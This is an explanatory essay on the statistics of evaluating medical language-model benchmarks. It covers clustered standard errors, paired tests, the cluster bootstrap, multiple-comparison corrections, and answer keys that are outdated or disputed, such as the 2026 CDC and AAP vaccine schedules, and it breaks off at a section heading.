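Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The *standard error* is the amount by which a score would typically vary from one draw to the next. For answers that are either right or wrong, it depends on the share of right answers, *p*, and the number of questions, *n*:

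standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of DriftMedQA's 2,145 current scenarios, so the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 2,145), or about 0.65 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so here it runs from 88.7% to 91.3%. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of these intervals would contain the model's true rate.

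A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the models are equally good.

All of this assumes that the questions are independent draws.

### Eleven scenarios about one recommendation

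Each version of a recommendation in DriftMedQA appears in eleven settings. A model that has learned an age limit will probably get most of the eleven scenarios right, and one that hasn't will probably get most of them wrong, so the later answers add less information than the first. Statisticians call a group of related items like this a *cluster*, and they measure the loss of information with the *design effect*:

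design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of items in each cluster, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between answers in the same cluster, which is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. Clustering multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect.

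Wu and colleagues do not report *ρ*. The table shows what different values would do to GPT-4o's adherence rate of 0.90.

| Assumed *ρ* | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% interval (points either side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,145 | 1.3 |
| 0.28 | 3.8 | 564 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 358 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 11 | 195 | 4.2 |

The value of 0.28 comes from MGSM, a similar test that consists of 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Miller calculated standard errors for it with and without clustering, and the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. Squaring that gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.28 for clusters of ten. Clustering roughly tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only a tenth for RACE-H, another reading test. The correlation therefore has to be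 measured for each test, and a figure of 0.5 for DriftMedQA is only a guess.

The recommendations are also clustered by subject. All 195 in DriftMedQA come from guidelines on HIV and diabetes, and two subjects are too few to estimate how much scores would vary across the rest of medicine. Even a correctly calculated interval therefore applies only to recommendations on those two subjects.

### DriftMedQA's published p-values

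In a May 2025 preprint, Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4o's balanced score of 0.65 was significantly higher than Llama-3.3-70B's 0.61 (p = 0.00033) and Qwen2.5-72B's 0.60 (p = 0.0006). They do not name the statistical test they used. The p-value is larger for Qwen2.5-72B even though its gap from GPT-4o is wider, which is possible but needs an explanation.

A simple test for two unrelated groups of 4,290 answers divides the gap by its standard error to get a *z-value*. For 0.65 against 0.61, the standard error is √(2 × 0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 4,290), or 0.0104, which gives a z-value of about 3.8 and a p-value of about 0.0001. For the second gap, balanced scores calculated from the separate adherence and rejection rates are less rounded, at 0.6475 and 0.599. They give a z-value of about 4.6 and a p-value of about 0.000004.

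The first result is close to the published one. If GPT-4o's less rounded score replaces 0.65 there too, the p-value becomes 0.0003, which matches almost exactly. But the second result is about 150 times smaller than the published 0.0006, and even the most favourable rounding would raise it to only about 0.00004. This simple test therefore did not produce both published figures.

Clustering would change the simple test's result. A design effect of 6 divides every z-value by √6, which lowers the first gap's z-value from 3.8 to 1.6 (p ≈ 0.12) and the second gap's to 1.9 (p ≈ 0.06). With a design effect of 3.8, as the MGSM figures suggest, the first gap would be borderline significant.

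However, a design effect of 6 may be too high for the balanced score, because it assumes that getting a recommendation's current version right is unrelated to getting the altered version right. A model that endorses one version may be more likely to endorse the other, as Ministral-8B apparently was. When it endorses both, it gets one right and the other wrong, and the two partly cancel out in the balanced score. If the correlation between right answers on the two versions were −0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 10 × 0.5 − 11 × 0.2, or 3.8 again.

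Some of the other differences are large enough to remain significant after any of these corrections. For example, GPT-4o leads Qwen2.5-72B by nearly 12 points in rejecting altered versions. Even if each model had given the same answer in all eleven settings, the simple test would give a p-value of about 0.01. Their adherence rates are closer, at 0.90 and 0.92. The simple test gives a p-value of 0.02 for that difference without adjusting for clustering and 0.35 with a design effect of 6, so it is unclear which model follows current advice better.

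### Comparing two models on the same questions

The simple test also doesn't account for both models having answered the same questions. If they tend to get the same recommendations wrong, a harder sample of questions lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them much the same. *McNemar's test* accounts for this pairing by counting only the questions that exactly one model answered correctly.

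Suppose two models each judge 100 altered recommendations, with one scenario for each.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 50 | 12 |
| Model A wrong | 3 | 35 |

Model A answers 62 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 53. A paired test excludes the 85 questions that both got right or both got wrong, because they don't show which model is better. Model A was right on 12 of the other 15. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that was right on each of these questions, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, would be 0.035. An unpaired test on the same scores gives 0.20.

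A quick approximation squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum. Here that gives 9² ÷ 15, or 5.4, for a p-value of 0.020, which is too low. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), a study of social bias in language models, uses the approximation when there are more than 25 disagreements and the exact coin-toss calculation when there are fewer than 10. A computer can do the exact calculation for any number of disagreements, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

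McNemar's test does not account for clustering. If each of the 100 recommendations appeared in eleven settings, and each model's answer to a recommendation never changed between settings, the disagreements would be 132 to 33 instead of 12 to 3. The p-value would fall below one in a trillion even though the extra settings added no information. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) justifies the test on the grounds that pairing accounts for the dependence that arises when the same personas evaluate identical questions for every model. Pairing does account for dependence between models, but answers to related questions can still depend on one another.

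McNemar's test on individual scenarios can't have produced the published p-value of 0.0006 either. GPT-4o was wrong on 10% of the current scenarios and Qwen2.5-72B on 8%, so exactly one model can have been right on at most 18% of those. On the altered scenarios, they were right 39.5% and 27.8% of the time, so the maximum is 67.3%. Across both sets, only one model can have been right on at most about 1,830 scenarios. GPT-4o got about 208 more scenarios right overall, so the z-value would be at least 208 ÷ √1,830, or 4.9, and the p-value at most about 0.000001.

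Wu and colleagues may have averaged the results across scenarios for each recommendation and then compared the 195 averages. This would produce the published p-value for GPT-4o's lead over Qwen2.5-72B if that lead had a standard deviation of about 20 points across recommendations, which is plausible. A standard deviation of about 15 points would explain the p-value for Llama-3.3-70B. The lead over Qwen2.5-72B would then have the larger p-value, despite being wider, because it varied more between recommendations. In that case the published figures already allow for clustering. But this is a reconstruction, and a mistake in one of the figures would explain them just as well.

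### Resampling whole recommendations

A *paired cluster bootstrap* handles both the clustering and the pairing. It imitates a new draw of questions by reusing the ones the testers already have. For two models on DriftMedQA, the steps would be:

1. Put all 22 scenarios about a recommendation in one group, with both models' answers to each.
2. Draw 195 groups at random, returning each to the pool after drawing it, so that some recommendations appear several times and others not at all.
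3. Calculate both models' balanced scores on the drawn groups, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 differences and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% confidence interval.

Suppose model A got 5, 3, 0, −1 and 1 more scenarios right than model B on five recommendations. Its lead is 8 out of 110 scenarios, or 7.3 points. One bootstrap draw might include the first recommendation twice and leave out the second, for a lead of 10 scenarios (9.1 points). Another might include the fourth twice and leave out the first, for a lead of 2 (1.8 points). The lead depends heavily on one recommendation. This shows up in the bootstrap because each recommendation's scenarios are drawn or omitted together, whereas resampling individual scenarios would obscure it.

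Zeng and colleagues used this method for ChronoEvo, where each guideline revision contains 5.5 changes on average, all with the same topic, authors and writing style. They resampled whole revisions 10,000 times and used the same samples for both models in every comparison.

Zeng and colleagues' results show how much precision pairing can restore. Qwen3-32B fully incorporated 4.7 percentage points more of the changes than Qwen3-4B, with an interval from 2.2 to 7.2, or 2.5 points either side. An unpaired calculation that treated all 1,709 changes as independent would have given about 3.3 points either side. The paired interval is narrower even though it allows for clustering. GPT-5.6 Sol's two-point lead over GPT-5.6 Luna would not be significant in the simple unpaired test (p = 0.17), but Zeng and colleagues found that it was.

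Pairing helps more when the models' scores are more strongly correlated across questions. Miller gives an example with a correlation of 0.5 and states that pairing reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. This seems to be a mistake, because the example's figures give a paired variance of 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which is half the unpaired value of 1/6. If pairing also halved the variance for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the clustered z-value for their gap would rise from 1.6 to 2.2, for a p-value of about 0.03. Pairing could therefore make the gap statistically significant again after clustering, but confirming this would require the models' answers to individual questions.

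### Regression with clustered errors

A *logistic regression* can separate several influences on the score, which is hard to do by bootstrapping one gap. For example, it can estimate whether self-diagnosis scenarios lower a model's rejection rate after allowing for the kind of edit. The tester makes a table with one row per answer, listing the model, the version shown, the kind of edit, the setting and the recommendation. The regression estimates how each of these changes the odds of a right answer. It also needs a term that lets the difference between models vary with the version shown. Without that term, one model's better adherence could cancel out its worse rejection and make the two models look the same.

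Ordinary regression treats every row as independent, so the last step is to replace its standard errors with clustered ones. Miller gives the formula for the simplest case, an average score. It amounts to this:

1. Subtract the average score from each answer's score.
2. Add up the results within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total, and add up the squares.
4. Take the square root, and divide it by the number of answers.

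Suppose a model averages 0.9 and gets all eleven scenarios about one recommendation right, so each answer is 0.1 above the average. Squaring these differences separately and then adding them, as the ordinary standard error does, gives 0.11. Adding them first and then squaring the total, as the clustered standard error does, gives 1.21, eleven times as much. When answers in a cluster vary independently, positive and negative differences tend to cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one.

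Zeng and colleagues clustered the standard errors by guideline revision in their regression on outdated content. Changes of strength, expansions of the patient group, restrictions of the patient group and procedural changes all had significantly higher odds of retention than additions. Successive revisions of the same guideline could also be related, so they repeated the analysis with the 275 guideline histories as clusters. All four kinds of change remained significant.

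Their other tests, including the McNemar's test used to compare the standard and stronger prompts, do not adjust for clustering. This probably did no harm, because they also report cluster-bootstrap intervals for the same comparisons. For outdated-content retention, McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.001, and the cluster-bootstrap interval of −2.6 to −0.6 points implies about 0.002. Clustering matters less here because it depends on how similar the prompt's effect was within a revision, rather than how similar the answers were.

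The chi-squared test, which checks whether a rate differs among several groups, is less robust. Zeng and colleagues found that retention differed among the 12 kinds of change (χ² = 22.46, p = 0.021), but the significance threshold for 12 groups is 19.68, so a design effect of 1.15 would make the result non-significant. The test is also less accurate when groups are small, and five of these groups would be expected to have fewer than five cases of retention each. The regression is better evidence for the same conclusion. The chi-squared result for full incorporation was already not significant (p = 0.068), and a design effect above 1 would weaken it further.

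### Testing many differences at once

Seven models form 21 pairs, so with three scores (adherence, rejection and balanced) and five kinds of edit, DriftMedQA allows 21 × 3 × 5 = 315 comparisons. If all seven models were equally good at everything, about 16 of these would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and a researcher who reported only those would be reporting differences that don't exist.

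Two common corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. The *Holm correction* limits the chance of even one false finding. With *k* tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ *k*, the next with 0.05 ÷ (*k* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1 ÷ *k*, the second with 0.05 × 2 ÷ *k*, and so on. It then counts as significant the largest p-value that meets its threshold and all the smaller ones.

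The table applies both to invented p-values for one pair of models.

| Kind of edit | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment modality | 0.001 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Diagnostic threshold | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Recommendation intensity | 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Implementation | 0.044 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| Clinical context | 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

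Without a correction for multiple comparisons, four differences are significant. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves three, and Holm leaves two. Holm is better for a few planned comparisons where falsely claiming a difference would have serious consequences, such as when a hospital is choosing between two products. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for searching many categories for patterns to investigate further.

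A bootstrap interval describes the uncertainty in one gap between models, so a study that tests several gaps needs a separate correction. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), Gemini and Grok assigned the same 546 patient descriptions to medical specialties. Gemini alone was right on 17 and Grok alone on 6, which gave a p-value of 0.035. This was one of four planned comparisons, and the Holm correction raised the p-value to 0.104. A bootstrap interval for the same gap excluded zero because it was not adjusted for the other three comparisons.

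Correcting for multiple comparisons changed a conclusion in ChronoEvo. In its regression, replacements had about half the odds of full incorporation that additions had, with a p-value of 0.013, and changes of strength had a similar result with the same p-value. Zeng and colleagues tested 11 kinds of change against additions, and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction raised both p-values to 0.070, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The four findings on outdated content remained significant after the same correction.

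The result also depends on which tests count as one family. Comparing seven models on three overall scores takes 63 tests, so the strictest Holm threshold is 0.05 ÷ 63, or 0.0008, and both published p-values for GPT-4o's balanced score would pass it. With 315 tests, the strictest threshold is 0.00016, and the same p-values would pass only if enough of the other tests had smaller ones. Researchers can avoid arguments over the choice of family by listing their main comparisons before they see any results.

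Leaderboards involve even more comparisons. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* ranks 20 models on 900 cases, which makes 190 pairs. It reports that 140 pairs are distinguishable with no correction for the number of comparisons, and 86 with a wider interval. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 73.5, but is not distinguishable from the next four models, the lowest of which scored 68.5.

### Asking a model the same question several times

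Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model may endorse a recommendation once and reject it the next time. This adds noise to the score, on top of the noise from the choice of questions. Testers can reduce the noise by asking each question several times and averaging the answers. In an example from Miller, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition can't cut the variance by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

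Repeated answers to a question form a cluster, so counting them as separate questions would make the same mistake as counting all 4,290 scenarios as independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, cites Miller for the claim that allowing for repeated answers can more than triple the standard error. But Miller's figure comes from related questions about the same passage, so the increase for repeated answers may be different.

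If a model answers a yes-or-no question without reasoning first, and the developer gives access to its internal probabilities, the tester can record the probability of "yes" instead of a single answer. This is better than repeating the test because it removes the random noise completely.

Testers can also turn off the randomness, so that the model always gives its most probable answer. Zeng and colleagues did this for Qwen3-4B. Miller advises against it if the only aim is to reduce noise. A model that says "yes" to one question 60% of the time and to another 40% of the time would then always say "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. In Miller's even-spread example, turning off the randomness triples the variance between questions, which repeating the questions cannot reduce. Turning it off makes sense if users will run the model that way.

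### Small categories and small gaps

DriftMedQA has only 22 pairs on clinical context, which give 242 scenarios of each version. If a model rejected 40% of the altered scenarios, the ordinary 95% interval would extend about 6 points either side. With a design effect of 6, it would extend about 15 points either side, from 25% to 55%, which is too wide to distinguish most of the seven models.

The usual formula can also fail with so few items. If a tester used only the neutral scenario for each of the 22 recommendations and a model got them all right, the formula would give a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that the model could never make a mistake. Bootstrapping would fail in the same way, because every resample would contain only right answers. An exact calculation gives an interval from 85% to 100%.

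Miller gives a formula for how many independent questions a test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size at the 5% level:

*n* = 7.85 × *ω*² ÷ *δ*²

Here *δ* is the gap between the models and *ω*² is the variance across questions of the difference between their scores. This version leaves out the noise from random answers. Miller takes *ω*² to be 1/9 and finds that detecting a gap of three points requires 969 questions. With the corrected value of 1/12, it requires 727.

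Suppose *ω*² is also 1/12 for DriftMedQA, with each recommendation's average score counted as one observation. A comparison using all 195 recommendations could then reliably detect a gap of about 5.8 points, and one using only the 22 on clinical context could detect a gap of about 17. GPT-4o's leads of four and five points on the balanced score are both below 5.8. Reliably detecting a four-point gap would take about 409 recommendations. Writing more scenarios about the same 195 would help much less, because it would not add observations.

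A gap that is too small for a test to detect may still be real. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) compares models that look for hidden disagreements in 300 conversations. One scored 0.518 and another 0.495, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.14). The paper attributes this to the sample size, because 300 conversations give limited power to detect differences below 0.03. The other eight models were at least 0.088 behind, and all of those gaps were clearly significant.

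### Whether a significant difference matters to patients

With enough questions, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so a p-value cannot show whether a difference matters in a clinic. With the stronger prompt, about 27 fewer of Qwen3-4B's 1,709 answers retained outdated content (interval about 10 to 44). That reduction matters if the outdated content was a dangerous dose, but much less if it was wording slightly stronger than the new guideline's. Clinicians would have to read the answers to find out which it was.

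Testers should report a confidence interval for the gap in each rate as well as in the balanced score, because the balanced score does not show which kind of error changed.

It also helps to decide in advance how large a difference would justify a change. Suppose a hospital would add the stronger prompt only if it raised full incorporation by at least five points. The observed gain was 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +2.7. This result is not significant, but the whole interval is below five, so the hospital can rule out a gain large enough to matter. If the interval had run from −10 to +12, the result would also have been "not significant", but the hospital could not have ruled out either a worthwhile gain or a large loss.

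## Answer keys that are outdated, disputed or already shown to the model

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for mistakes in the answer key. A key goes out of date when the guideline behind it changes, and an answer that is right for one country or professional body may be wrong for another. Even when the key is correct, a right answer may show only that the model can copy it if the answers were in its training data or prompt.

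### Newer guidance, lower score

*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) turned 55 decision trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) into 7,747 multiple-choice questions. Each path through a tree describes a kind of patient and ends in a recommendation. Language models wrote patient cases for the paths. The recommendation at the end of the path became the correct answer, and those at the ends of the tree's other paths became the wrong options. Li and colleagues cite the guidelines as they stood in May 2023, while Huang and colleagues describe the source as the 2024 versions. NCCN issues four to six versions of the lung cancer guideline a year, so it has changed a good deal since either date.

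Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on MedGUIDE's liver and lung cancer questions before and after training it on the 2026 guidelines. Experts also compared MedGUIDE's old answers with the latest guidelines and found that 92.2% of the liver answers were still right, but only 43.8% of the lung answers. The table adds the results on SEER-Bench, Huang and colleagues' own cancer-staging test. The scores after training come from the best of four question formats, in which several patient cases share one list of possible answers.

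| Questions | State of the key | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE, liver | 92.2% still current | 63.1 | 82.1 |
| MedGUIDE, lung | 43.8% still current | 32.7 | 23.2 |
| SEER-Bench, liver | Checked against current guidelines | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| SEER-Bench, lung | Checked against current guidelines | 44.8 | 58.4 |

A tester who had only MedGUIDE's lung questions would have concluded that the training made the model worse at lung cancer.

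The outdated key explains part of that loss but may not explain all of it. A model that followed the 2026 guideline perfectly would score 43.8% on the lung questions, because only that share of the key's answers is still valid. The retrained Qwen3-4B scored 23.2%, so it must have missed at least 47% of the questions whose answers were still valid.

Other results show that a lower score on an old key does not prove that a model has learned the new guidelines. AlphaEdit, a method that changes particular facts in a model's weights, lowered the lung score to 20.8%, but it also lowered the liver score to 55.7%. Training another model, Llama-3.1-8B, on fill-in-the-blank questions about the new guidelines raised its score on the outdated lung key from 36.4% to 42.4%. Separate scores for the changed and unchanged questions would help explain these results, but Huang and colleagues do not report them.

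The question sets also look small. In the main results, 12 of the 18 liver scores are multiples of 1/84, and 12 of the 18 lung scores are multiples of 1/168. If there were 84 liver questions and 168 lung questions, the lung score fell from 55 right answers to 39, which gives a p-value of about 0.05 in a simple unpaired test. The liver score rose from 53 right answers to 69, which is clearer evidence of a change (p ≈ 0.006).

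### How current is the newer test?

SEER-Bench has its own problem with dates. Its 1,992 cases come from American cancer registry records that end in 2023. A language model turned each record into a patient case that omits one part of the cancer's stage. The model under test has to supply the missing part, and the correct answer comes from the registry.

The staging rules for lung cancer changed on 1 January 2025. Huang and colleagues give the example of a 3.5 cm tumour that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the chest. Under the old rules it was stage IIIA, and drug treatment followed by surgery was an expected option. It is now stage IIIB, which is usually treated with chemotherapy and radiotherapy without surgery. Physicians checked every SEER-Bench case against the latest guidelines, which should have removed cases whose registry stage is now wrong. But a case with the same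 stage under both sets of rules cannot show whether a model has learned the change.

Huang and colleagues found that using an earlier staging rule would change the answer in only 2.5% of the cases, or about 50. Training raised the model's accuracy on those cases from 56% to 62%, a gain of three cases. The rise in lung cancer accuracy from 44.8% to 58.4% is therefore good evidence of better staging, but only weak evidence that the model replaced an old rule with a new one.

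### Why leading models still matched the old key

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored above 80% on the outdated lung questions. The answers to 56.2% of these questions had changed, so getting every still-valid question right would account for only 43.8 points. The remaining points must have come from choosing the old answer on changed questions. GPT-5.4 scored 82.1%, so it chose the old answer on at least 68% of the changed questions ((82.1 − 43.8) ÷ 56.2).

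| Model | Score on the outdated lung key (%) | Minimum share of changed questions answered the old way | SEER-Bench, all cancers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1 | 73% | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.1 | 68% | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.8 | 39% | 62.3 |
| GLM-5 | 58.6 | 26% | 63.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.6 | 12% | 67.3 |

(These minimums assume that the experts' 43.8% applies to the questions the models answered. It does not correspond to a whole number out of 168, so the experts may have checked a different set.)

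The two models may simply have learned the old guideline and kept it, but the format could produce the same result. MedGUIDE takes all its answer options from the old tree, so the current recommendation may not be among them. If it is missing, even a model that has learned the 2026 guideline has to choose the closest option, which will often be the old answer.

The old answer may also still be acceptable. Huang and colleagues print a question about a patient with a particular lung cancer mutation, for which the answer changed from "systemic therapy" to "zongertinib or systemic therapy". The update added a drug without withdrawing the earlier treatment, so a model that chooses the old answer is behind the guideline but has not recommended anything the guideline rules out. (The options for this question include zongertinib, which the old tree would not have offered, so somebody must have rewritten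 them.)

Some questions also contain their own answers. Li and colleagues told the models to write each case from the path without its final recommendation. But their sample question, about a form of leukaemia, mentions a plan to give six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy and then asks what the consolidation therapy should be. A careful reader could choose the correct option, "Arsenic trioxide consolidation", without knowing any version of the guideline.

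MedGUIDE has also been public since May 2025, so newer models could have been trained on its questions and answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the MedGUIDE answers, including its own, but self-grading cannot explain GPT-5.4's score.

None of these explanations accounts well for the spread between models. Kimi-2.5 scored only 25.0% on the same lung questions but 66.7% on liver cancer. The simplest way to find out more would be to add the current recommendation to the options for every changed question. If GPT-5.4 then chose it, the earlier score was due to the missing option. If GPT-5.4 still chose the old answer, it probably favors the old advice.

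### What an old key does to adherence and rejection

An outdated answer key can penalise a model for following current guidance. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with advanced bladder cancer. Its 2025 guideline dropped the recommendation after the drug's US approval for that cancer was withdrawn. On a yes-or-no test with a 2024 key, a model that now rejects the drug would lose a mark for adherence, and one that still endorses it would gain one.

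An outdated answer key distorts the rejection rate less than the adherence rate. A recommendation that was already out of date in 2024 is usually still out of date, so rejecting it remains correct. If a fifth of a test's "current" recommendations have since changed, a perfectly up-to-date model would have an adherence rate of 80% and usually a rejection rate of 100%, so it would look like a model that refuses too much.

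Invented versions are less predictable, because a guideline committee may later adopt one. For example, one of DriftMedQA's edits replaces metformin with GLP-1 receptor agonists. If a later edition of the diabetes standards made the same change, both answers for that pair would reverse.

### When current guidelines disagree

Two current guidelines can conflict. National bodies may set different thresholds, as with the Korean definition of obesity, or recommend different drugs because different ones are available. Professional societies in the same country can also weigh the same evidence differently.

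Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice on 82 topics. They wrote 731 pairs of patient scenarios, each pair with one answer key for the United States and another for elsewhere, and told the models which region the patient was in. The seven Gemini models scored an average of 11.1 percentage points higher on the American versions. On the international versions, they sometimes used local terms, such as the British emergency number 999, while applying American criteria.

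A preference for American advice explains only part of the gap. Putting the correct regional guideline in the prompt only narrowed the gap to 5.4 points, so the international scenarios may also be harder. Web search raised the international scores by 4.2 points and barely changed the American ones. Supplying the wrong region's guideline sharply lowered scores on both sets of scenarios. A product that retrieves a genuine, current guideline from the wrong region can therefore give a worse answer than a model with no guideline.

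### One answer under two vaccination schedules

Two bodies in one country can come to disagree, as they have over childhood vaccination in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, used to publish a schedule each year that other bodies endorsed, according to NEJM Clinician's *An overview of the Recommended Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule*. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for children's doctors, now publishes a schedule that differs significantly from the CDC's.

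On 5 January 2026, the CDC cut its routine childhood vaccine recommendations from 17 diseases to 11 (Hasan, 2026, *Understanding the 2026 Childhood Vaccination Schedules*). The AAP's schedule covers 18. AJMC's *AAP Breaks With CDC, Maintains Broader 2026 Childhood and Adolescent Vaccine Schedule* (2026) lists the disputed diseases as respiratory syncytial virus, rotavirus, influenza, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, COVID-19 and meningococcal disease. The CDC moved these vaccines into two other categories rather than withdrawing them. Vaccinate Your Family's *What Parents Need to Know About the 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* describes the categories as recommendations for high-risk groups and "shared clinical decision-making", in which the family and a clinician decide together.

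The two bodies also disagree about the grounds for the change. AJMC reports that the CDC modelled its schedule largely on Denmark's and that federal officials presented no new data. Sean O'Leary, who chairs the AAP's infectious diseases committee, makes the same criticism in *What is the difference between the AAP immunization recommendations and other vaccine schedules?* The AAP still presented its own schedule in *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026), a page for parents dated 17 August.

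Suppose a test asks whether a healthy infant with no special risks should receive the rotavirus vaccine.

| Model's answer | Under the AAP's 2026 schedule | Under the CDC's January 2026 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, as a routine vaccine for every infant | Correct | Wrong: keeps superseded advice |
| Not routinely; only for infants at high risk or after a discussion with a clinician | Wrong: fails to recommend a routine vaccine | Correct |
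| The AAP recommends it routinely, but the CDC's January 2026 schedule does not | Correct if the scoring accepts a comparison | Correct if the scoring accepts a comparison |

The choice of answer key can greatly change a model's score. If a test asked about routine vaccination against each of the AAP's 18 diseases, a model that always said yes would score 100% under the AAP's schedule and 61% (11 of 18) under the CDC's. A model that followed the CDC's schedule exactly would score 61% under the AAP's and 100% under the CDC's. Both models would average 81% across the two keys, so the average would not show which schedule either model's answers matched.

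The AAP key is also a weak test of current knowledge. The AAP kept recommendations that the CDC had also made, so a model whose training ended in 2024 could answer most of these questions correctly without knowing anything published in 2026. The CDC key would reveal the missing update, but an LLM judge using it would mark the routine answer as outdated, even though the AAP, the main professional body for American paediatricians, still recommends it.

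The question should name the body and the date, for example "According to the AAP's schedule of January 2026". Testers who want to know what a model would tell ordinary users can leave the body out, but they should then accept an answer that reports the disagreement between bodies. For a deployed product, the hospital or health service can decide before testing which schedule its clinicians follow. This is a policy choice, and scoring a model against one schedule does not show that the schedule has better evidence behind it.

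An answer key's date matters even when the key follows only one organization. The AAP issued immunization recommendations in August 2025 and again in January 2026. HealthDay's *AAP Issues Updated Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule* (2026) describes the second set as largely unchanged, but that set added clesrovimab to the options for respiratory syncytial virus. A question about that virus could need a new answer after five months, while most other answers stayed the same.

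### Giving the model the answers

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of improving models on DriftMedQA, and both used the test's own recommendations.

The first was retrieval, which added two similar current recommendations to each prompt. A program found them by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The database it searched held only the test's own 195 current recommendations, so it always contained the correct one.

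The second was direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning that uses pairs of responses. For each piece of advice *x*, the training data contain a chosen response, *y*₁, which endorses the current version, and a rejected response, *y*₂, which endorses the altered one. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(*β* log [*p*(*y*₁|*x*) ÷ *p*₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − *β* log [*p*(*y*₂|*x*) ÷ *p*₀(*y*₂|*x*)])

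Here *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, *β* controls the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, *p* and *p*₀ are equal, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If *β* is 1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22.

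Wu and colleagues trained three of the smaller models in this way until each got all 195 pairs right. They then tested the models on the patient scenarios, with and without retrieval. The table shows the conflict ratio, which is lower when a model endorses both versions of fewer pairs.

| Model | Baseline | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
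| Ministral-8B | 0.34 | 0.40 | chart only | 0.10 |

Retrieval alone made both models contradict themselves more. It raised their adherence rates and lowered their rejection rates, so they became more likely to agree. One likely reason is that an altered recommendation closely resembles the correct one, so a model that does not compare the two carefully may treat the retrieved text as support for the altered version.

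The most informative result is from Llama-3-8B. After fine-tuning, it had memorised the right answer to all 195 pairs, yet its conflict ratio on the scenarios fell only from 0.45 to 0.43. Similarly, when Li and colleagues trained models on MedGUIDE's decision trees and then asked questions based on the same trees, most of the models gained little. They also put the relevant tree, including the correct recommendation, in the prompt. This raised the score of Meditron-70B, a medical model, from 0.230 to only 0.462 on an accuracy measure that gives more weight to questions with more options.

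Combining retrieval with fine-tuning worked best for all three fine-tuned models. A model can lower its conflict ratio by refusing more often, but the combination also had the highest balanced score, so more frequent refusal cannot fully explain the result.

### What scenarios about memorised pairs test

These scenarios test whether a model that has already seen a rule can apply it to a patient. That skill is useful, and the experiment shows that models can lack it. The setup also resembles one real use, since a hospital updating a model would naturally train it on all the recommendations it wants followed, or store them in a database.

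But real databases are much larger. CPGBench contains 32,155 recommendations, and the right one is harder to find among that many than among 195. When Bergamaschi and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash pick up to five of 354 clinical topics by title, it found the right one for 97.3% of treatment scenarios but only 56.1% of scenarios in which the diagnosis was still open. A real collection may also contain old guidelines, which DriftMedQA's database did not. On scenarios about recently changed guidance, supplying the new edition raised the Gemini models' adherence by an average of 15 points, while supplying the old one lowered it to well below what it was with no guideline.

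The experiment also cannot show whether fine-tuning taught the models medicine. Wu and colleagues wrote all the altered versions, so a model might learn to recognise their style of editing. It might also memorise the 195 false statements and reject scenarios that closely repeat them, or become more likely to reject scenarios in general.

### What held-out recommendations would add

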